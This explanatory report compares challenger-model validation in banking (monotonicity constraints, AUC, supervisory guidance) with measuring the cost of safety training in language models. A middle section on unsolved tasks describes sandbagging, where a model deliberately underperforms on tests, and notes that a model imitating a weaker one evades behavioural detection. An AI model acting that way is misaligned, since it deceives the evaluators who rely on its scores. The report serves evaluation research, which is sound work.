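# Using less restricted challenger models to audit safety-constrained AI systems

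## What a challenger model is and what the gap can mean

A challenger model is an alternative model used to assess the one an organisation actually uses, called the production model. A validator, the person or team who checks that a model works as intended, compares the two. Banks have long made such comparisons for models that estimate a borrower's risk of default. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now make them too. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its Claude models that comply with requests the public versions refuse. Production models in both industries work under constraints, and this section concerns challengers with fewer constraints. If the less constrained model does better on a test, the constraints might have lowered the production model's score. The production model might also have an ability that it does not show, or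 the difference might be an artefact of how the validator built and tested the challenger.

In lending, "challenger" more often means a candidate to replace the production model. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes how a lender keeps most customers on its current strategy, the champion, tests a variant on less than 10% of the traffic, and promotes the variant if it shows clear gains. A safety audit uses the challenger only as a reference, as banks sometimes do when validating models. The Open Risk Manual's *Challenger Model* notes that a bank's validation unit may build a challenger while reviewing an existing model, and Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, advise comparing a model with both simpler and more complex alternatives. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions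 benchmarking against other models as a validation tool. It also asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

### Where a constraint can sit

In this report, a constraint is any limit on what a model may compute or say. Some constraints are part of the model's structure. A lender can build a credit model so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default, even if risk rises with income in the data. Sudjianto and Zhang describe another structural limit, which lets a model add up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs but allows no interactions among three or more, so that a reviewer can see what each input does. To get a challenger, the validator trains a second model on the same data without the constraint, as *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) did for five credit datasets.

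Developers constrain language models mostly through training. They teach refusal through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. The matching challenger is a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests and never trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers may not already have such a version. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for refusal and other goals at the same time, in which case there is no earlier, unrestricted stage and someone has to make a helpful-only model specially.

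Other constraints, called safeguards, operate outside the model. They are classifiers that read a request or an answer and can block it, and monitors that can stop an agent's actions. Safeguards don't change the model itself, so a validator can remove them by turning them off. A deployed system usually has both trained refusals and safeguards, so a challenger with only one of these removed is still constrained. Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish two sets of results, one from testing before any safety measures apply (pre-mitigation evaluation) and one from testing again with the measures in place (post-mitigation evaluation).

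### Two quantities behind one number

A validator may want to know how much the constraints reduce the production model's performance on legitimate work. For language models, this loss is usually called the alignment tax when safety training causes it. The validator may instead want to know what the production model could do but does not show, which matters because a user may talk the model out of its refusals and someone who steals the model can train them away. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes performance from competence. A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a failed performance does not imply that the competence is missing. The validator's first question is about performance, and the second is about competence.

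A refusal can be a fault or the intended result of a safety constraint, depending on the request. If a system administrator asks for help closing a hole in the company's own server and the model declines, the constraint has blocked legitimate work. If someone asks for working ransomware and the model declines, the constraint has worked as intended, and the challenger's success on the same request measures the ability that the constrained model withheld. Nobody can interpret the gap from a test that pools both kinds of request, so the validator has to sort the tasks beforehand.

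Bowen and colleagues showed that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. They tested models that were current in early 2025 and could not get unrestricted versions, so they estimated knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions innocuous enough that the models almost never refused. They then measured compliance with dangerous requests using open-ended rewrites of the same material, 39 of which a classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Comparing each model with an unrestricted version of itself would presumably have shown a much larger gap for o1, even though the two models had similar knowledge.

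### Why the pair has to match

Suppose a challenger scores 65% on a test and the production model scores 51%. The production model's constraint is one possible cause of the difference, but the challenger may also have been trained on more data, trained for longer, or tested with better elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* estimates that it can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model shows and the score it could reach with the best elicitation. If a validator spends a week refining prompts for the challenger but runs the production model as it comes, part of the measured difference comes from that extra work.

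*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the test set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also shows how small handicaps compound. If nine features of the set-up each preserve 95% of a model's performance and act independently, the model retains 63% of its performance. (The paper calls independence a simplification, because the features interact in practice.) By the same arithmetic, five such handicaps would lower a score from 65% to about 50%. Sloppy testing could therefore produce a gap of about 15 points between two copies of the same model.

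The remedy is a matched pair of models that have the same starting point and training data, take the same tests, and differ only in the constraint. Using identical prompts is not quite enough, because a prompt tuned on one model may work badly on the other. The validator should do the same amount of prompt tuning for each model.

How close a pair comes to this ideal depends on where the constraint sits. With a filter, the match can be exact. With a credit model, it can be nearly exact, because the validator trains the model twice, once with the constraint and once without. A close match is harder to achieve with trained refusals, because the fine-tuning that removes them changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that also hold everything else it has learned. This may weaken some skills and add others. If the fine-tuning data include worked solutions to dangerous tasks, the challenger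 shows what an attacker with those data could make of the model. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what the production model can already do.

### A worked example

Suppose the validator does have a matched pair and gives both models one attempt at each of the same 200 tasks.

| | Production model solves | Production model does not solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger solves | 90 | 40 | 130 |
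| Challenger does not solve | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The challenger succeeds on 130 of 200 tasks (65%) and the production model on 102 (51%), a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 52 tasks on which the models differ. The challenger alone succeeds on 40 of these and the production model alone on 12, which gives the 14-point difference ((40 − 12)/200 = 0.14). The 90 tasks on which both succeed and the 58 on which both fail don't affect the gap.

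Chance could have produced some of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference on each task instead of from two separate averages. Let $d_i$ be +1 where only the challenger solves task $i$, −1 where only the production model does, and 0 otherwise. The mean $\bar d$ is the gap, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{52 - 200 \times 0.14^2}{200 \times 199}} \approx 0.035$$

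or 3.5 points. A validator who treated the two scores as unrelated would get 4.9 points, because that calculation ignores the fact that both models tend to find the same tasks easy or hard. With pairing, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 21 points.

McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models on identical items, supports the same conclusion using only the 52 tasks on which the two models' outcomes differ. The statistic is $(|40 - 12| - 1)^2/(40 + 12) \approx 14.0$, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is still unknown.

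To find the cause, the validator has to read what the production model did on the 40 tasks that only the challenger solved. If it refused 24 of them and tried but failed the other 16, the refusals account for 24/200, or 12 points. Subtracting the 12 tasks that only the production model solved from the 16 failed attempts leaves a net loss of 4 tasks, or 2 points, from weaker attempts. The formula above gives this remainder a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it may well be zero. The constraint clearly made the production model decline more often, but there is no good evidence that it made the model worse at the tasks it attempted.

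The meaning of the 12-point gap depends on the tasks. If all 200 are legitimate work, the gap is work that users lose to refusals. If the developer wants to prevent all 200, the gap is ability that the refusals block, and the main concern is the 51%, because the production model still completed 102 forbidden tasks.

One attempt per task is weak evidence about any particular task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise caused by the choice of questions from the noise caused by a language model giving different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the second kind is typically larger. The 3.5 points already account for both, so the overall gap still holds, but some of the 40 and some of the 12 would probably come out differently on a second run. Averaging over several attempts reduces the second kind of noise.

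A null test helps to show how much of a gap could arise by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero by construction. If two runs of the challenger disagreed on 24 of the 200 tasks, with each run solving 12 that the other failed, the validator would have little reason to treat the 12 tasks that only the production model solved as evidence of a real difference between the models.

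### What the unsolved tasks leave open

The production model may still be able to do the remaining 58 tasks, even though its unrestricted counterpart failed them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do.

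Some failures are bad luck. A challenger that solves a task one time in four will probably fail if it gets a single attempt, but it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Poor tooling can also cause failures. Barnett and Thiergart cite a set of tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding program that supplies tools and structures its work), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. Removing refusals would not have supplied that scaffolding, so a challenger can still fail for reasons other than refusal.

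The challenger may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs worse on a test than it can. Removing refusal training may not remove this tendency. If both models in a matched pair sandbag on the same tasks, the gap on those tasks is zero, and the tasks look exactly like the 58. Researchers study sandbagging with password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret string, so they know in advance which ability is hidden.

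Mahran (2026) describes this difficulty mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A system that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as though it could not, but a system that cannot tell them apart cannot fake that ability. Thorough testing therefore exposes an ability that a model lacks, but can miss one that it has. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, an evaluator who sees only its behaviour cannot detect the imitation. A developer who concludes from failed tests alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model performed as well as it could.

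The challenger does provide a lower bound on the underlying model's capability. In the example, the two versions between them solved 142 of the 200 tasks, so the validator can report that the underlying model can solve at least 71% of them in this set-up. This holds only if lucky guesses are unlikely and making the challenger did not teach it the answers. Bowen and colleagues accept that such results are lower bounds and recommend that policymakers keep a safety margin above them.

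How much margin is needed depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse by people, evaluators only have to find whatever an attacker could find, and that access to a model without safety training gives evaluators an advantage as long as nobody steals that model. They see no comparable standard for a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had drawn out.

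## Banks: what constraints cost a credit model

Banks have long compared models, and their supervisors have written advice on how to read the results. In the United States, the main text for fifteen years was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The guidance asked validators to check that a model's design made sense, to monitor the model in use, and to compare its forecasts with what happened. The monitoring included benchmarking, which means comparing the model with another model or data source.

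The full text, which the OCC (2011) published as its own bulletin, gives examples of benchmarks. A bank can compare its credit model with one from a vendor or an industry consortium, or with data from a credit bureau. For models that price securities, it can often use an alternative that is more accurate but too slow to run every day. That alternative is already a less constrained challenger because, unlike the production model, it doesn't have to deliver a price on time.

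If the two models disagree, the bank should investigate where the difference comes from, how large it is, and whether such a comparison would normally produce one. This may lead the bank to revise its model. But the supervisors warned that a difference does not necessarily mean the production model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction, made with different data or methods. They also warned that a close match, though it counts in the model's favour, can give the bank "a false degree of comfort", presumably because two models built on the same flawed data will tend to make the same mistakes.

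The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook booklet for bank examiners, described in more detail how banks use benchmark models, which it also called challenger models. Developers typically built the benchmark alongside the production model, then analysed and documented the differences in performance. Validators could build another one later and track both models over time. If the production model underperformed and nobody could explain why, the bank could use the benchmark to guide adjustments, or run it in place of the production model until the problem was fixed.

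That section of the handbook is no longer in force. The OCC's 17 April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded the whole booklet and the agency's copy of the 2011 guidance.

### The guidance now in force

On the same day, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions benchmarking only once, in passing. It suggests that for some models, interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. This suits machine learning models, which often have no economic theory behind their form for a reviewer to check. The new text omits the earlier advice on what to do about a discrepancy but does not contradict it.

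The definition of effective challenge has also changed slightly. In 2011 it meant critical analysis by "objective, informed parties", and it depended on their incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 replaces incentives with independence and calls for challenge throughout a model's life. The 2011 guidance generally called for validators with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the verdict, while the new guidance puts the rigour of the review ahead of organisational structure.

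The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. They expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also left generative and agentic AI out of its scope, as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit model but not its chatbot. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more damage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

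### Monotonicity and AUC

A monotonicity constraint, like the earlier rule about income, fixes the direction in which an input can move a prediction. If a model has such a constraint on debt, the lender can assure a customer or a supervisor that paying off debt never raises the predicted risk of default, provided nothing else changes.

Many credit models use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree divides borrowers at thresholds, such as debt at 40% of income, and gives each group a correction. With the constraint on, the software rejects any split that would give the high-debt group a lower risk than the low-debt group, and limits later corrections so that they can't reverse the order.

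The usual score for these models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged. Validators therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Lower scores are better.

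Suppose a test set has 100 borrowers, 10 of whom default, and two models whose only input is debt relative to income, in four bands. The lowest band has 40 borrowers and 1 default. The lower-middle band has 30 borrowers and the upper-middle band 20, with 5 defaults between them. The highest band has 10 borrowers and 4 defaults. In the training data, 13% of the lower-middle band defaulted but only 6% of the upper-middle band, so the unconstrained model ranks the upper-middle band as safer. The constrained model can't lower its risk estimate as debt rises, so it gives both middle bands a risk of about 10%.

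There are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. Under the constrained model, the defaulter in the lowest band ties with 39 repayers, which is worth 19.5 pairs. Each of the 5 middle defaulters outranks those 39 and ties with the 45 repayers in the middle bands, for 61.5 pairs. Each of the 4 defaulters in the top band outranks 84 repayers and ties with 6, for 87 pairs. So

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 \times 19.5 + 5 \times 61.5 + 4 \times 87}{900} = \frac{675}{900} = 0.75$$

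The unconstrained model's AUC depends on how the five middle defaults fall in the test data. The last column of the table gives the constraint's cost as a share of the unconstrained AUC, a measure that *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* calls the Price of Monotonicity:

$$\mathrm{PoM} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%$$

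| Test defaults, lower-middle band | Test defaults, upper-middle band | Unconstrained AUC | Constrained AUC | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 3.6% |
| 3 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0% |
| 2 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 0.722 | 0.750 | −3.8% |

The models are the same in all three rows. If the dip in the training data reflects something true about borrowers, the constraint discards useful information and the constrained model performs worse than the unconstrained one. If the dip was a fluke, the constrained model performs as well or better, because the constraint stopped it from learning the dip.

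### What the constraint costs on real data

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, by the independent researcher Petr Koklev, measured how monotonicity constraints affect model performance on five public datasets with three boosting libraries: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each of the 15 combinations of dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with monotonicity constraints and one without, using the same inputs and the same split between training and test data. He selected the settings for both models from the same list, which had 625 combinations for most datasets and 256 for the largest. Each model got the combination that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on two-thirds of the training data and checks on the remaining third.

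Koklev estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, then scores both models on it and computes the performance lost to the constraints. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 draws form the interval.

| Dataset | Training / test cases | Inputs (constrained) | Default rate | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
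| Lending Club | 829,347 / 225,277 | 8 (3) | 20.0% | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 / 45,000 | 10 (6) | 6.7% | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 / 9,000 | 23 (9) | 22.1% | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 / 3,151 | 64 (41) | 4.7% | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% |
| German Credit | 700 / 300 | 20 (4) | 30.0% | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% |

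The ranges cover the three libraries. On the two largest datasets, the constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. The largest reduction was 2.9%, for LightGBM on the Polish company bankruptcy data. Ten of the 15 intervals for the reduction in AUC lie above zero, so the reduction is often detectable even where it is too small to matter much.

A 2.9% loss in AUC is larger than it sounds because random guessing already scores 0.5. If the unconstrained model's AUC is 0.80, the loss brings it to about 0.777, erasing nearly 8% of the model's advantage over guessing. Other measures worsened much more on the Polish data. The Brier score worsened by about 13%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more weight on finding rare defaulters without too many false alarms, fell by 14–16%. A bank that sets loan prices or capital from predicted probabilities would care more about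 these losses than about the loss in AUC.

It isn't clear why the constraints reduced performance so much on the Polish data. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained inputs relative to the sample size may explain it. But German Credit has almost exactly the same ratio, between five and six constrained inputs per thousand training cases, and its loss was small, with two of its three intervals ruling out a loss as large as 2%. The share of inputs under constraint doesn't explain it either, because Give Me Some Credit has 60% of its inputs constrained, close to the Polish 64%, and lost almost no performance. Five datasets are too few to separate these factors from the rarity of defaults or from whether the borrowers are companies or people.

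The bootstrap redraws only the test data, so the intervals don't reflect how much the models would change with different training data. That change could be large on German Credit, which has only 700 training cases. Koklev also constrained an input only if economic reasoning and earlier research gave it a clear direction and the training data agreed. I expect a bank that sets directions by policy, without checking its own data, to lose more predictive performance.

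To measure the effect of bad constraints, Koklev trained XGBoost models with the direction of every constraint reversed, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. On Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%, and on Lending Club it reached 9.7%. This positive control shows that the comparison can detect a harmful constraint and that these models can't fully compensate for one by using other inputs, which makes the very small losses on the large datasets believable.

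On the Polish data, though, the performance loss was only 1.6 times as large when the directions of the constraints were reversed. Koklev takes this to mean that constraints in any direction substantially reduce performance on this dataset. He also proposes that a bank should reconsider its constraints when they reduce performance about as much as reversed ones. By that standard, the 41 Polish constraints should be reconsidered.

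### What a regulator gets for the price

So far, the loss from constraints has been in accuracy. The lender wants accuracy, but a regulator may want other things as well. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out what a regulator gains or loses by constraining a lender's model when their aims differ.

The economists consider two policies. The regulator can require a simple model that it can read in full, here a linear regression on five variables. Or it can let the lender keep a complex model and constrain a summary of it, which the economists call an explanation. The regulator produces this summary by fitting a linear regression of the model's predictions on five variables, and accepts the model only if the regression's coefficients match values it has set.

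Suppose first that the two sides only care about different borrowers. In theory a fully flexible model then serves both, because the best prediction for any one borrower is the same whoever is asking, and a simplicity rule just makes things worse. If they disagree about the predictions themselves, let $f$ be the lender's ideal prediction function and $f^P$ the regulator's. The complex model with a constrained summary is better for the regulator if and only if

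$$\min_{\beta}\int \left(f - f^{P} - x_{S_1}'\beta\right)^2 d\mu \;<\; \min_{\beta}\int \left(f^{P} - x_{S_2}'\beta\right)^2 d\mu$$

where $x_{S_1}$ are the variables in the summary, $x_{S_2}$ those in the simple model, and $\mu$ is the distribution of borrowers. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary fails to capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal model that a simple model can't express. A simplicity rule is worth having only if the disagreement is harder to describe in a few variables than good credit scoring is.

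Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 variables to predict repayment over the next 24 months, and held out a fifth of the files for testing. In the first application, the regulator wants smaller differences between minority and other applicants. An "agnostic" summary uses the five variables that best predict repayment, and a "targeted" one uses the five that best predict group membership. They calculated the approval gap by assuming that the lender accepts everyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 85%.

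| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary constrained | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary constrained | 0.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 points | 3.5 points | 0.1142 |

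The targeted constraint raises the error by about 10% and closes the approval gap. Restricting the lender to a simple model is more severe, yet it raises the error by about 18% and still leaves a gap of 1.8 points. However, the closing of the gap under the targeted constraint depends on the 85% cut-off. Measured by average predicted repayment, the gap is slightly smaller under the regulator's own simple model than under the targeted constraint.

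In the second application, the regulator cares only about accuracy in a downturn, which the lender weights at 20%. The evidence is weaker here. The economists added 50,000 people whose recent card applications had failed, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. The targeted constraint reduced the error in the bad economy from 0.178 to 0.156 but raised it in the good one from 0.093 to 0.125.

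Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer the complex model with a constrained summary to any simple model. Their figures support this for the regulator, but only partly for the lender. With the lender's 80/20 weighting, its average error is 0.131 with the complex model under the targeted constraint, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with its own simple model. The lender would therefore prefer its own simple model if the regulator allowed it.

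### When the challenger scores higher

An unconstrained challenger can beat the production model for several reasons, each of which needs a different check. It may have found a real pattern that the constraint forbids, but it may also have learned noise, used data it shouldn't have had, or used a proxy for something the law or the bank prohibits.

Noise is the easiest to test for, because a fluke in the training data should not improve predictions for new borrowers. The best test uses loans from a later period. Koklev trained models on loans from 2007 to 2015 at Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, left out 2016, and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The unconstrained models had almost no advantage, so either they had learned little extra or what they had learned was no longer useful.

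A plot of predicted risk against a single input can also help, but it is weaker evidence. In the Taiwan data, the unconstrained XGBoost model's predicted risk dips in places as repayment delays get longer. Koklev calls the dips spurious, which seems right for a lender's purposes. But the same model beat the constrained version on test data by 0.8% of AUC (interval 0.3% to 1.3%), so some of what the constraints removed was useful, and the plot doesn't show which part.

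Leakage is harder to see. It happens when an input records something from after the lending decision, such as a balance that is updated every month in the loan file. Ordinary test data won't expose it, because the test files contain the late information too. Both models in a matched pair receive the same leaked input, but the constraint may limit how much the production model can use it, which makes the challenger appear better. To check for this, the validator can find out when each input was recorded, or run both models on live applications, where the later information doesn't exist yet and the challenger's lead should disappear. The 2011 guidance recommended a similar test for a model that a bank has adjusted. OCC examiners expected the bank to compare the forecasts of the old and new versions with actual outcomes.

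A forbidden proxy passes all of these tests because it does improve accuracy. The lender's model in Blattner and colleagues was not given applicants' minority status, but its unconstrained version still approved non-minority applicants more often. A person's average credit card limit and recent card use were among the variables that best tracked group membership. These variables predict repayment, but they also reflect past access to credit. Accuracy measures cannot determine whether a bank should use them. The validator needs approval rates by group and someone with the authority to decide what gap is acceptable.

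The remaining patterns are real and permissible. Age is a common example, since risk may fall and then rise again over a lifetime. Koklev advises against constraining it without good evidence. If the challenger does better because of such a pattern, the bank should drop the constraint that blocks it. A validator can look for that constraint by lifting them one at a time and retraining. Even for the 41 Polish constraints, this takes only 41 more models per library. Constraints can overlap, so lifting one may change little unless another is lifted too.

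A real pattern can also be temporary. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a home-equity line of credit, a loan facility secured on the borrower's house. They suppose that having one is a good sign in a strong economy and a bad sign in a weak one. A constraint that let it count only against the borrower would appear to hurt the model's performance in every test on data from good years, but would start to help in a recession. The validator's test data therefore need to include a downturn, or the test will overstate how much the constraint hurts performance.

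### Simpler models as benchmarks

Validators often do the reverse and compare the production model with a simpler benchmark, to see whether the added complexity is worth having. In the credit card data, the boosted trees on 518 variables had an error about 15% lower than the lender's linear model on five. If the errors had been equal, the bank would have had little reason to use the boosted trees, which are much harder to explain.

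If the simple benchmark outperforms the production model, the production model has a problem. It was less constrained and had at least as much information, so the likely causes are overfitting, a fault in its data, or a change in the borrowers since training. If the production model does better, the questions about noise, leakage and proxies apply to it instead of the challenger. Constrained models can also serve as such a benchmark. On Lending Club data, Koklev's constrained CatBoost model had a Brier score 0.2% better than the unconstrained one. The interval for the difference excludes zero, but a difference that small would rarely change a decision.

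A simpler benchmark model can help decide whether a more complex model's complexity is justified, but it can't help detect concealed ability, because a weaker model's failure at a task provides no evidence about whether a stronger one could do it.

### Why credit is the easy case

Concealed ability is hardly an issue with a monotone credit model. The boosting software never creates splits that violate the constraint, so the finished model contains no unconstrained version for an applicant to elicit or a thief to restore. The gap between this model and its unconstrained challenger measures lost performance, plus any noise, leakage or proxies the challenger picked up.

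For the loans a bank made, the validator can also eventually check which model's predictions were closer to what happened. Within about two years a borrower has either defaulted or not, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so Blattner and colleagues had to make an assumption about them. Outcomes also arrive late, and the economists point out that a run of defaults may come from bad luck rather than a bad model.

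The challenger is also harmless to build. For most of Koklev's datasets, tuning one pair of models took 3,750 training runs (625 settings × 3 folds × 2 models), on data that anyone can download. The validator runs the unconstrained model on old files, so it makes no lending decisions. A bank's files need protecting, but the production model was trained on the same ones. Someone who stole the challenger would have a credit model that ranks borrowers slightly differently from the one already in use.

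## Language models: measuring what safety training costs

The alignment tax is the language-model counterpart of the price of monotonicity, but it is harder to measure. A credit model gives a number for every borrower, while a language model can also decline to answer or answer too vaguely to be useful. Safety training can therefore make answers less accurate or less detailed, or lead the model to refuse harmless requests, and a test for one of these effects may miss the others. Each estimate also depends on a less restricted model for comparison, and researchers have used several kinds.

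### Early estimates

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a general concern that alignment imposes a "tax", leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They tested a mild intervention. Before each test question, they placed a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then compared the model's scores with and without the prompt. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

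OpenAI tried a stronger one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model to predict which answers contractors would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher with the reward model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made the model worse at several standard tests, so they added a term to the training objective:

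$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the model in training. The $\beta$ term penalises drift from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model after the first step. The new $\gamma$ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. In the table, all models have 175 billion parameters and were given a few solved examples before each question.

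| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (accuracy) | 61.4% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses in this table, but it helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model after plain RLHF scored 13.1, and InstructGPT, the version with pretraining text, scored 15.2. In experiments on a smaller model, raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its default did not reverse the losses.

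These figures measure the performance lost by training a model to please its raters. They are often cited as the loss from safety training, but OpenAI hadn't trained InstructGPT to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues let it produce harmful output if the user asked for it, which makes it closer to a helpful-only model than to today's production models.

Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, can also damage calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer an 80% probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration, a change that a test scoring only accuracy would not detect.

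The damage may be partly reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported the same problem in other RLHF models and found that adjusting a single temperature setting, which spreads out a model's probabilities, largely fixed it on several tests. That helps a validator who can see the probabilities, but not a user who sees only text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) maintains that post-training still hurts calibration, though it cites OpenAI's GPT-4 result for the central claim. It partly blames tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. That part of the problem would come from how developers score models, not from safety training.

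### Reasoning models

The largest recent estimates come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had made from Qwen-32B-instruct, with five passes through 1,000 safety examples. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

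| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

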